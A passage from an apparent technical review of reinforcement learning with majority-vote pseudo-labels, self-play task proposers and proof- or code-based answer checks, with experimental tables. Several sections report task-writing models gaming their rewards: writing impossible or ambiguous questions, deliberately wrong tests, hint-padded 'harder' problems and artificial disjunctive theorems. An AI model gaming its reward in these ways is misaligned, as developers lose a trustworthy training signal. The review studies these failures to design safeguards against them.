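The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After 20 steps of training on votes, the shrinkage was 0.02 and the misdirection was 0.24, which gives a cosine of 0.97.

A wrong label has little influence even on its own problem. With 64 to 128 problems per update, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. This figure slightly understates the gradient's influence because the measure grows with the square of the change. A share of 0.38%, for example, corresponds to a change about 6% as large. But the other problems clearly have much more influence. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the whole first update would still raise the true reward on 82% of the 76 problems in the batch whose majority answer was wrong.

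### Why unrelated errors cancel

Suppose 100 wrong labels each add an error of length 1 to the update. If all the errors point the same way, their sum has length 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum has length about 10, the square root of 100. The true gradients share a direction because many problems benefit from the same improvements, so their sum grows faster than the sum of unrelated errors.

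Wilson and colleagues express this as

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority, and s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of one error and one true gradient. The alignment ρ_e is the average agreement in direction between two errors, and ρ_g is the same for two true gradients. If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is 0 and R shrinks towards 0 as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do share one, R settles at ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g), and a larger batch can't remove it.

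For example, suppose 40% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.26 for 256 problems and 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, R is 0.45 for 256 problems and still 0.40 for 10,000.

In the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of the true gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, the average alignment was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

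This may also explain the experiment with 32 wrong majorities. If the errors have almost no common direction, then the vote's gradients must still contain whatever the true gradients have in common on those problems. Even a batch of only wrong majorities could then push the model in a useful direction.

Part of that common direction may have little to do with mathematics. At the start of Wilson and colleagues' training, a third of the responses contained no readable final answer. These responses scored 0 under both rewards, so training with either one taught the model to finish its solutions in the required format. Their main comparison doesn't include a reward for format alone, so we can't tell how much of the agreement this explains.

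### The same number of errors in two arrangements

Random errors are the simplest case. If a checker reverses each reward with probability ε, a right answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε. The gap between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so

average update = (1 − 2ε) · G_true

With 30% of rewards reversed, the average update is 40% as long but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared such random flips with a rule that takes the reward away from the longest right answers and gives it to the shortest wrong ones until it has reversed the same share of rewards. The rule favours short answers on every problem, so its errors add up.

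Comparing the directions takes some care, because even two true updates computed from different problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. Wilson and colleagues therefore divided the problems into two halves and corrected for this noise:

corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

X compares the vote's update on one half with the true update on the other. Y compares the two true updates, and Z compares the two vote updates. The result estimates the cosine for a very large batch and can slightly exceed 1 by chance. The table shows the results of replacing the vote with partly reversed true rewards.

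| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Reversing about 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact. Reversing the same share based on length turned the update slightly away from the true one. For majority votes, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models, two of them from the Llama family. A reward for self-certainty did worse, at 0.54 to 0.95, because it favours confident answers on every problem.

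Collapse fits this account. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors can't cancel.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% reversed. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case, so a good average direction isn't always enough for training to succeed.

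### Where votes fall behind true rewards

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, with two runs per reward. The table shows its accuracy on all 500 problems of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Reward | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.747 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 0.772 |
| True reward | 26.2 points | 0.845 |

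Votes produced about nine-tenths of the gain in single answers but only a quarter of the gain in majority answers. Most of the improvement was therefore sharpening, but not all of it, since some majority answers on hard problems were corrected.

It isn't clear why the two runs separate if their updates point in nearly the same direction. Doubling the number of problems per step to 512 didn't close the gap. Small errors may be building up over time. Over nine steps, the vote's errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

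Another possible reason is that the main comparison leaves out problems on which all 16 answers earned the same true reward (92 of the first 256). When all 16 are wrong, the true reward contributes nothing, but the vote can still reward one of the wrong answers. Including these problems raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, but that figure describes a very large batch, and real batches are smaller. The harm would probably be greatest for training sets with many problems the model can't solve.

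Wilson and colleagues also recommend taking the vote from the current model. At step 20, pseudo-labels from the untrained model were right on 33% of problems, compared with 35% for the current model's, but produced only 63% of the true update instead of 98%. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that fixed pseudo-labels worked about as well as repeated votes and were more stable. Their evidence comes from complete training runs, so it is the better guide to long training.

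### Why some models tolerate wrong labels better

Rahman and colleagues studied three kinds of weak supervision: very few training problems, wrong labels, and rewards based on votes or confidence. They compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

When trained on only eight maths problems with true rewards, the models learned at very different speeds. The middle column shows how long each model's training reward took to reach 99% of its maximum.

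| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Llama model mastered its training problems fastest, but what it learned helped least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it mostly memorised the answers.

In one test of wrong labels, a share of the true answers was replaced with the model's own most common wrong answer. Majority voting produces similar errors when the majority is wrong, so this test is more relevant to voting than one with randomly flipped labels. On maths and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%. For Llama on maths, the training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so the model learned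 wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Qwen also got worse from 50% on the graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, so its tolerance seems to come from familiarity with a subject. Wilson and colleagues found that the direction of the first update was as good for Llama as for Qwen, so that direction can't predict tolerance either.

Rahman and colleagues found that faithful reasoning was a better predictor of a model's success than variety of answers. Reasoning counted as faithful if a language model judged that the written steps justified the final answer and were consistent with it. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, but on maths, many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. Across all three subjects, the models that learned best had the most variety among their faithful answers.

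This is a correlation across a few models. To test it, Rahman and colleagues varied the preparation that had let Llama 3.2 3B benefit from voting. They included or omitted the mathematical text, and used solutions with or without the full reasoning.

Training on full reasoning made the model's reasoning more faithful and helped it learn from eight problems or from majority votes. Adding the mathematical text made these gains much larger. With 70% wrong labels, full reasoning helped only when combined with the mathematical text. The text alone brought modest gains, and only with wrong labels.

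This shows that preparation matters, but not that faithfulness is the cause. Long written solutions also teach a model useful methods and how to check its work, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward

Some models improve under almost any reward, which is a serious objection to all this evidence. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

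| Answers that earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the majority | 27.1 points |
| Answers that matched a wrong majority | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 points |

A random reward achieved most of the 27.1-point gain from the vote, so a researcher who tested only the vote might give it too much credit. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes harmed them.

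Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO caps changes in a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the cap never restricts its rise. Shao and colleagues argue that the cap therefore favours what the model already tends to do. When they removed it, random rewards no longer brought consistent gains.

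For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. Its answers were usually more accurate when it did this, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this for any problem. On freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers of the model as the source of its switch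 to memorised answers.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's general training, and the other from shortly after it had started on more selective, task-focused data. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9.

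Results varied widely between runs. When trained on answers from the earlier version, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. This variation may explain why the two studies differ, since a few lucky runs can make a random reward look much better than it is. Wu and colleagues also found training on random rewards unstable.

Gupta and Joshi recommend controls that would address most of the objection: comparing results against a random reward and a format reward, using more than one model family, and testing on problems newer than the model. Few studies use all of these controls. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

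By this standard, the experiment with 32 wrong majorities is the weakest evidence, because it used one Qwen model and test problems that predate the model's release. Shao and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on a larger scale, and rewarding models for matching a wrong majority rarely worked outside the Qwen family. They suggest that wrong labels can help because many are close to the right answer, so they still reward mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the model learns from these labels to state an answer clearly.

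Wilson and colleagues' comparison of updates is more robust because it covers two model families and includes a random reward, whose update had a cosine near zero with the true reward's update. Their training results are more open to doubt, since Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models. But memorisation can't easily explain why true rewards beat votes on the same model and test. Rahman and colleagues also used two model families, and Qwen's difficulties with graph puzzles support their view that prior training matters.

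### Small sets or fresh problems

The results of He and colleagues favour small training sets, since larger ones led to collapse. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, so that errors don't accumulate on the same problems. The two recommendations address different risks, although they seem to conflict.

A small set limits how far the model can drift. Variety makes each update less misleading, but training can still continue until the model finds an answer that wins every vote.

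Fresh problems don't prevent collapse by themselves. When He and colleagues trained on their largest set, of 16,384 problems, the model collapsed even though it had seen most problems only once. The run's 600 steps, with 32 problems each, amounted to about 1.2 passes through the set. Wilson and colleagues never repeated a problem, but their run of 26 steps was too short to show whether the model would have collapsed later.

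The number of problems per update also differed. If errors are unrelated and the true gradients have an alignment of 0.02, an update on 32 problems has about 1.9 times as much misdirection as one on 256. Larger batches might therefore delay collapse. Testing this would require varying training set size and batch size separately, over long runs and on several model families.

Until then, a small set suits a developer who wants to adapt a model to particular questions and can accept that some wrong answers will become entrenched. For general improvement, large batches of varied problems make more sense, provided that the developer stops training before the model collapses.

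A model that writes its own tasks can produce unlimited new problems, but they may not be varied. If it keeps writing the same kind of ambiguous question and misreads each one in the same way, the errors will push training in the same direction, and adding more questions won't cancel them out.

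## Rewarding the model that writes the tasks

Yang and colleagues point out that generated tasks help only while they stay varied, solvable and relevant. A proposer that gets no feedback can fail to meet any of these conditions. It may keep writing the same kind of question, and its questions don't get harder as the solver improves.

Developers try to reward the proposer for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. If the proposer earned more whenever the solver succeeded, it could keep asking questions like "What is 2 + 2?" If it earned more whenever the solver failed, the easiest way to get the full reward would be to write an impossible question, such as a word problem with a number missing.

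### Three reward rules and a filter

In Absolute Zero, the solver tries each new task several times, and Zhao and colleagues compute its success rate s. The proposer's reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model that writes the tasks gets a higher reward for harder tasks, but no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. It gets a penalty for a proposal that fails the filters, such as a program that crashes.

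Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train a proposer to write maths questions, which no interpreter can check. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

| Rule | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (success rate) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
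| R-Zero (agreement) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

On paper, Absolute Zero's rule favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve. In practice it favours easier ones than that, because the success rate comes from only a few attempts. If the true success rate is 10%, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time, and the proposer then gets nothing. For a true success rate of q, its average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

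The expected reward is about 0.47 at a 10% solve rate, 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%, and it peaks at 0.65 at 26%. The exact shape of the rule may not matter much. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) used R-Zero's formula in Absolute Zero, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

Huang, Yu and colleagues chose 50% because of a theoretical result about how much a solver has left to learn. The KL divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant, and this bound is largest when p is one half. But the best possible solver here is the one that earns the most reward, and in R-Zero the solver earns reward by matching the vote.

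R-Zero also penalizes repetition. It groups questions in a batch that share much of their wording, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (SQLM; Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The solver answers each maths question four times, and the proposer earns 0 if all the answers agree or all differ, and 1 otherwise. For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with the task and earns 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all.

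The programming rule can reward the proposer for writing a wrong test. If the solver writes a correct program, the proposer earns nothing when all five tests are right, but earns the full reward when one is wrong, because the program then passes only four. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard to ensure the generated questions are reasonable.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, don't reward the proposer at all. Their model writes new questions from a mixture of 500 human-written examples and its own recent questions, and a filter discards a question if

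- its wording is too close to an existing question
- it mentions an image, graph or picture, which the model can't see
- it is unusually long or short
- the majority answer's share of the votes is too high or too low

Fang and colleagues report that training without the last check led to reward hacking. With all four checks, SeRL raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 52.6% in three rounds. The model scored 48.6% after the first round, compared with 49.7% after one round of training on 7,500 human-written problems with true answers. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was much smaller, from 74.2% to 75.8%.

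### How much a trained proposer adds

Two of these studies also trained a solver on questions from a fixed proposer. The R-Zero figures are averages over seven maths benchmarks, and the SQLM figures are accuracy on single tests.

| Experiment | Before training | Fixed proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
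| SQLM, three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| SQLM, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| SQLM, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

Training the proposer helped in all five experiments, but in three of them most of the gain occurred even without it. The SQLM scores are somewhat inflated because Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues report each run's highest test accuracy at any point.

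Variety seems to matter at least as much as difficulty. When Huang, Yu and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, R-Zero's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. In SQLM, the solver learned less from a set of 6,400 questions written before training than from questions written one at a time during training. The pre-written set was less varied, even though the prompt had asked for a wide range of difficulty.

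R-Zero uses no outside questions or answers, yet it brought the 4B model's average to within a point of the 50.6 that the same model reached on these benchmarks when trained on human-labelled problems. Using R-Zero before training on human-labelled problems added 2.35 points over training on those problems alone.

### Paying for disagreement

R-Zero rewards the proposer most for questions on which the solver's vote is least reliable. For example, the proposer might ask for the second largest number in the list 5, 5, 3, which is ambiguous because 5 appears twice. If half of the solver's answers are 5 and half are 3, the proposer receives the full reward of 1, even though the tied vote makes the pseudo-label arbitrary. A clear question that the solver answers correctly nine times out of ten earns only 0.2.

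Agreement of 50% can also be a good sign. If the other half of the answers are scattered over many different numbers, the majority answer is probably right and the question is a useful challenge. The reward is the same in both cases. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, similarly criticizes the score for capturing "only how confused the solver is".

Huang, Yu and colleagues filter out bad questions by keeping only those of the 8,000 candidates in each iteration on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. They reason that very low agreement often means an ambiguous question. The filter requires 80,000 solver answers per iteration. It removes questions on which nearly every answer is different, but it keeps those on which the answers split evenly and discards those with eight or more matching answers, where the vote is most trustworthy.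 A similar filter lowered the share of valid questions in the loop that Li and colleagues studied.

Even so, R-Zero did worse without the filter. The maths average dropped from 49.1 to 47.4, and the average on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7. The experiment removed both limits at once, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from dropping confusing questions or easy ones.

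### Harder questions, worse labels

To find out how often the pseudo-labels were right, Huang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three iterations. They later repeated the check with Gemini on a different sample and added a fourth iteration. The table shows the results for the 4B model.

| Iteration | Labels right, according to GPT-4o | Labels right, according to Gemini | Solver's maths average |
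|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The questions got harder, as intended. The solver from the first iteration correctly answered 59% of that iteration's questions but only 47% of the third iteration's. The labels also got worse over the same period.

Both columns fall steadily, although the 8-to-14-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini means that neither is a precise measurement. Some of the gap may come from ambiguous questions, on which two careful judges can disagree.

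The solver kept improving through the third iteration, even though about half of its labels were wrong by then, by Gemini's estimate. This fits the evidence that wrong labels do limited damage if their errors are unrelated. The average rose by 5.5 points in the first iteration and by only about one more point over the next two, then fell.

Label errors alone don't explain when performance starts to fall. A 0.6B model got worse in its second iteration, when Gemini rated 53.4% of the labels correct, while the 4B model still improved when only 48.8% were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases.

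Using one model for both roles made the problem worse. The accuracy of its labels fell from 63.4% in the first iteration to 32.6% in the third, and its average maths score fell from the second iteration on. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### When a program supplies the answer

A hard task still gets a correct label if the answer comes from running a program. Suppose a solver gives the same wrong answer in half of its attempts and the right answer in a tenth. Under R-Zero's rule, the proposer gets a reward of 1 and the solver is trained toward the wrong answer. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gets 0.9 and the solver is trained toward the right answer, which the interpreter computed.

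Correct labels don't guarantee a better result. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised the 4B model's maths average to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to 49.9. But R-Zero's solver had practised on maths questions, and Absolute Zero's only on programs.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether sound tasks or sound rewards matter more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written. In some runs, a program entered training only if it ran without an error and gave the same output twice. In others, any readable program was allowed. The model started at about 14% accuracy and ended as follows.

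| Tasks that entered training | Solver rewarded for the right output | Solver rewarded for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran and repeated their output | 71% | 67% |
| Everything readable | under 1% | under 1% |

When the tasks were sound, rewarding agreement among sampled answers worked almost as well as rewarding the true answer. But even checking answers against the interpreter's output failed when the proposer wrote unsound programs, whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number.

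The proposer's reward may have contributed to the collapse. The published formula is 1 minus the solver's success rate. Unlike Absolute Zero's, it makes no exception for tasks that the solver never solves, so an impossible task earns the maximum reward. The filter might matter less under a better reward rule.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for right answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Ambiguous outputs therefore explain the earlier collapse of solvers rewarded for right answers, but solvers rewarded for agreement can lose accuracy even without ambiguous outputs.

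Even with the filter, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, which ran short of new problems at the right difficulty, rather than to the filter. When they let in up to 20% of the programs that the filter would have rejected, the share of proposals entering the pool hardly changed. Accuracy didn't improve either. With 5% of the rejected programs let in, it was about the same, but the solver's agreement exceeded its true accuracy on the training tasks by much more. With 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%.

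### Checking the problem before rewarding its difficulty

For maths problems, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, make the proposer write a solution too, and a verifier checks the pair before the solver sees the problem. The method, VHG, gives the proposer

- 1 − s if the verifier accepts the pair
- 0 if it doesn't

where s is the solver's success rate measured against the proposer's solution. Unlike in Absolute Zero, a problem that the solver never solves earns the full reward. This is safe as long as the verifier is reliable, because the proposer has already shown that the problem has a solution.

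Integrals suit this method well, because finding one can be hard but checking it only requires differentiation. The proposer might start from −1/x, multiply it by sin(ln|x|) and differentiate the product. The problem is then to integrate

(sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x²

A standard algebra program differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the problem.

The proposer first learned to write valid problems and then harder ones. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the solver's success rate on them rose slightly, from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% of the problems were valid and the solver's success rate had dropped to 17.6%.

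General maths problems have no such exact check. For these, Lai and colleagues used simple rules to reject malformed answers and near-copies. A stronger language model, DeepSeek V3.2, judged whether each problem was well-posed and its solution correct. GPT-5.4 then checked the problems selected to train the solver.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on competition integrals and general maths benchmarks. VHG ran for three iterations on integrals and one on general maths.

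| Training | Integrals | General maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8% | 67.6% |
| R-Zero, best iteration | 31.9% | 66.2% |
| VHG | 51.0% | 69.0% |

The gain over ordinary GRPO is large for integrals, where the check is exact, but only 1.4 points for general maths. The comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because VHG's proposer also started from existing problems and from demonstrations by a stronger model, and Lai and colleagues didn't equalise compute.

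The demonstrations don't seem to be responsible for the gain. In an ablation, adding them to ordinary GRPO training gave 42.9% on integrals and 67.5% on general maths, both below VHG's scores.

All the experiments together took an estimated 3,400 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Here too, the first iteration helped most, adding 20.0 points across the three integral benchmarks, while the second added 2.9 and the third 0.8.

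### Copies and pointless complications

VHG's proposer can write valid problems that repeat each other. When it wrote ten problems for each of a set of starting functions, only 102 of the 249 valid ones were distinct, even though only 0.15% of the integrals in VHG's training appeared under more than one starting function. Lai and colleagues therefore remove duplicates before training the solver, by comparing both the formulas and their numerical values.

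Near-copies are harder to catch in general maths. One of VHG's published examples starts from a problem about a triangle ABC, which gives

tan((B − C)/2) · tan(A/2) = 1/29 and tan((C − A)/2) · tan(B/2) = 1/27

and asks for tan((A − B)/2) · tan(C/2). The new version adds that the sides a and b are in the ratio 13 to 15. By the law of tangents, the first two conditions already imply this ratio, and the answer is (a − b)/(a + b), or −1/14. The "harder" problem is the old one with a large hint. The small solver failed it in every attempt, so it looked difficult, and the judge accepted it as a real change. Lai and colleagues warn that their judge can let through subtle errors and artefacts of reward hacking.

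Even a perfect check of the answers doesn't prevent this kind of drift. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems, with Lean checking the proofs. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related, simpler one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer learned to write long, artificial statements. Eventually, over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", which were hard to prove but taught the solver little.

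Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance to the unsolved one and for clarity. The proposer's reward is

(1 − s) · guide score

but it is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. With the guide, the share of such conclusions stayed close to that in the original theorems. When the researchers removed the guide, or stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, it went back to writing useless problems. When they kept the proposer fixed, the solver soon exhausted what its problems could teach.

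After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the theorems than a 671B model solved with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues estimate, from a curve fitted to the training results, that their method would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide requires an extra model call for every new theorem, and people had to write its instructions. The researchers ran a long trial, read the generated problems, and adjusted the instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

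Other methods try to improve on difficulty as a reward signal. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which several solvers disagree, although solvers could easily disagree on an ambiguous question too. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task moves the solver, and CPMobius, from He and colleagues, rewards it for changes in the solver's performance. Changes in performance are closer to what a developer wants from a task, but measuring them requires reliable answers for at least some test problems.

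## Checking the majority answer against outside evidence

A majority vote takes little compute, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the model's answers share. A developer can use the vote to pick one answer per problem, then test that answer with a proof checker or a short program. This takes one compute-heavy check per problem instead of one for every different answer. The developer also needs a rule for when the check is inconclusive, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that an answer is wrong.

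### A vote followed by a proof

In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues combine the vote with the proof checker Lean. The model samples eight rollouts for each maths problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Three other language models then try to prove it:

1. One translates the problem and the candidate answer into a formal statement, in up to eight versions.
2. One compares these versions with the original problem and picks a faithful one.
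3. One writes up to 16 proofs of the statement, which Lean checks until one succeeds.

If a proof succeeds, rollouts with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If none does, rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every rollout 0 would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback reward called ResZero:

- −cα + cα² for a rollout with the majority answer
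- α(z − z̄) + cα² for any other rollout

α is the majority's share of the rollouts. For each minority rollout, z is the share of the other minority rollouts that give the same answer. z̄ is the average of z over the minority, and c is the constant 0.01. The rewards in a group always add up to zero.

In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, ten gave the wrong answer A, five gave the right answer B and one gave the wrong answer C. If Lean can't prove A, z is 0.8 for each B rollout and 0 for the C rollout.

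| Answer | Rollouts | Fallback reward | Advantage under the fallback | Advantage under the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 10 | −0.002 | −0.02 | +0.77 |
| B (right) | 5 | +0.087 | +0.76 | −1.29 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | −0.413 | −3.62 | −1.29 |

The fallback makes B more likely but hardly penalises A. Its strongest effect is on C, the answer that nobody else gave.

If all the minority rollouts agree with each other, only the small terms with c remain, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges them. The advantages then equal those from majority voting with the signs reversed. For example, if seven of eight rollouts agree on an answer that Lean can't prove, the eighth gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. This helps if the eighth is right, but if the majority was right and the proof attempt merely failed, the update pushes the model towards a mistake. If all eight agree,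 every reward is zero, so the fallback can't correct a unanimous wrong answer.

### How JURY-RL compares with true rewards

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 human-written maths problems without using the answers. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in maths, coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True reward |
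|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

On average, JURY-RL did about as well as the true reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the true reward did better on the hardest maths problems, scoring 18.3% against 13.8% on AIME 2024 and 11.3% against 7.5% on AIME 2025. JURY-RL made up for this mainly on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test. It also kept the models' answers more varied. When Chen and colleagues counted a maths problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, JURY-RL beat the true reward by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

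ResZero scored higher than the other rules tried for unproved answers. Averaged over the three models, it scored 37.1, compared with 35.8 for giving no reward, 31.7 for rewarding a random answer, and 31.0 for rewarding the majority answer.

The last figure is odd. If the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, the method is just majority voting, which averaged 35.0 in the same study. Yet the two differ by more than seven points for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues blame the low score on rewarding majority answers that weren't proved, but plain voting rewards those too. Unless their code departs from their formula, the gap must be due to chance, perhaps because only one run collapsed.

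ResZero's 1.3-point lead over no reward is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. JURY-RL's lead over voting has more support. It appeared in all three models and again when the researchers trained a 14B model directly on test questions, where JURY-RL averaged 49.8% and voting 46.2%.

### From a word problem to a formal statement

Lean doesn't accept false proofs, yet 15.5% of the answers that JURY-RL's system confirmed on the training problems were wrong. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to the steps before the proof, where one model translates the problem and another checks the translation. For example, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0 if both are natural numbers, so choosing the wrong type of number can turn a false claim into a provable one. On MATH-500, 12.3% of the translations that the checking model approved were unfaithful. Still, the system was more reliable than a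 72B language model that judged the answers directly; 24.1% of the answers that model accepted were wrong.

Another danger is that some generated problems contain contradictory assumptions. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean could accept a proof of whichever answer won the vote. Even a faithful translation would preserve the contradiction. Chen and colleagues trained only on human-written problems, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

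### Running code to weight the votes

A check can also influence the vote without having the final word. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a second model read each rollout and write a Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem statement. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as several votes. The pseudo-label is

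the a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

where wᵢ is 5 for a confirmed rollout and 1 for any other. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1. The method needs no separate fallback, because unconfirmed rollouts keep their single vote.

In the group of 16, suppose the programs confirm three of the five B rollouts and one of the ten A rollouts. If a confirmed rollout counts as five votes and an unconfirmed one counts as one, B gets 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 votes and A gets 5 + 9 = 14, so B, the correct answer, wins.

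Liao and colleagues trained five small models on the questions from three maths benchmarks, without the answers. Weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.5 to 2.9 points depending on the model. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with plain voting and 20.8% with weighted voting. When the second model judged the rollouts without running code, the score was 18.3%, so running the programs accounted for about half of this gain.

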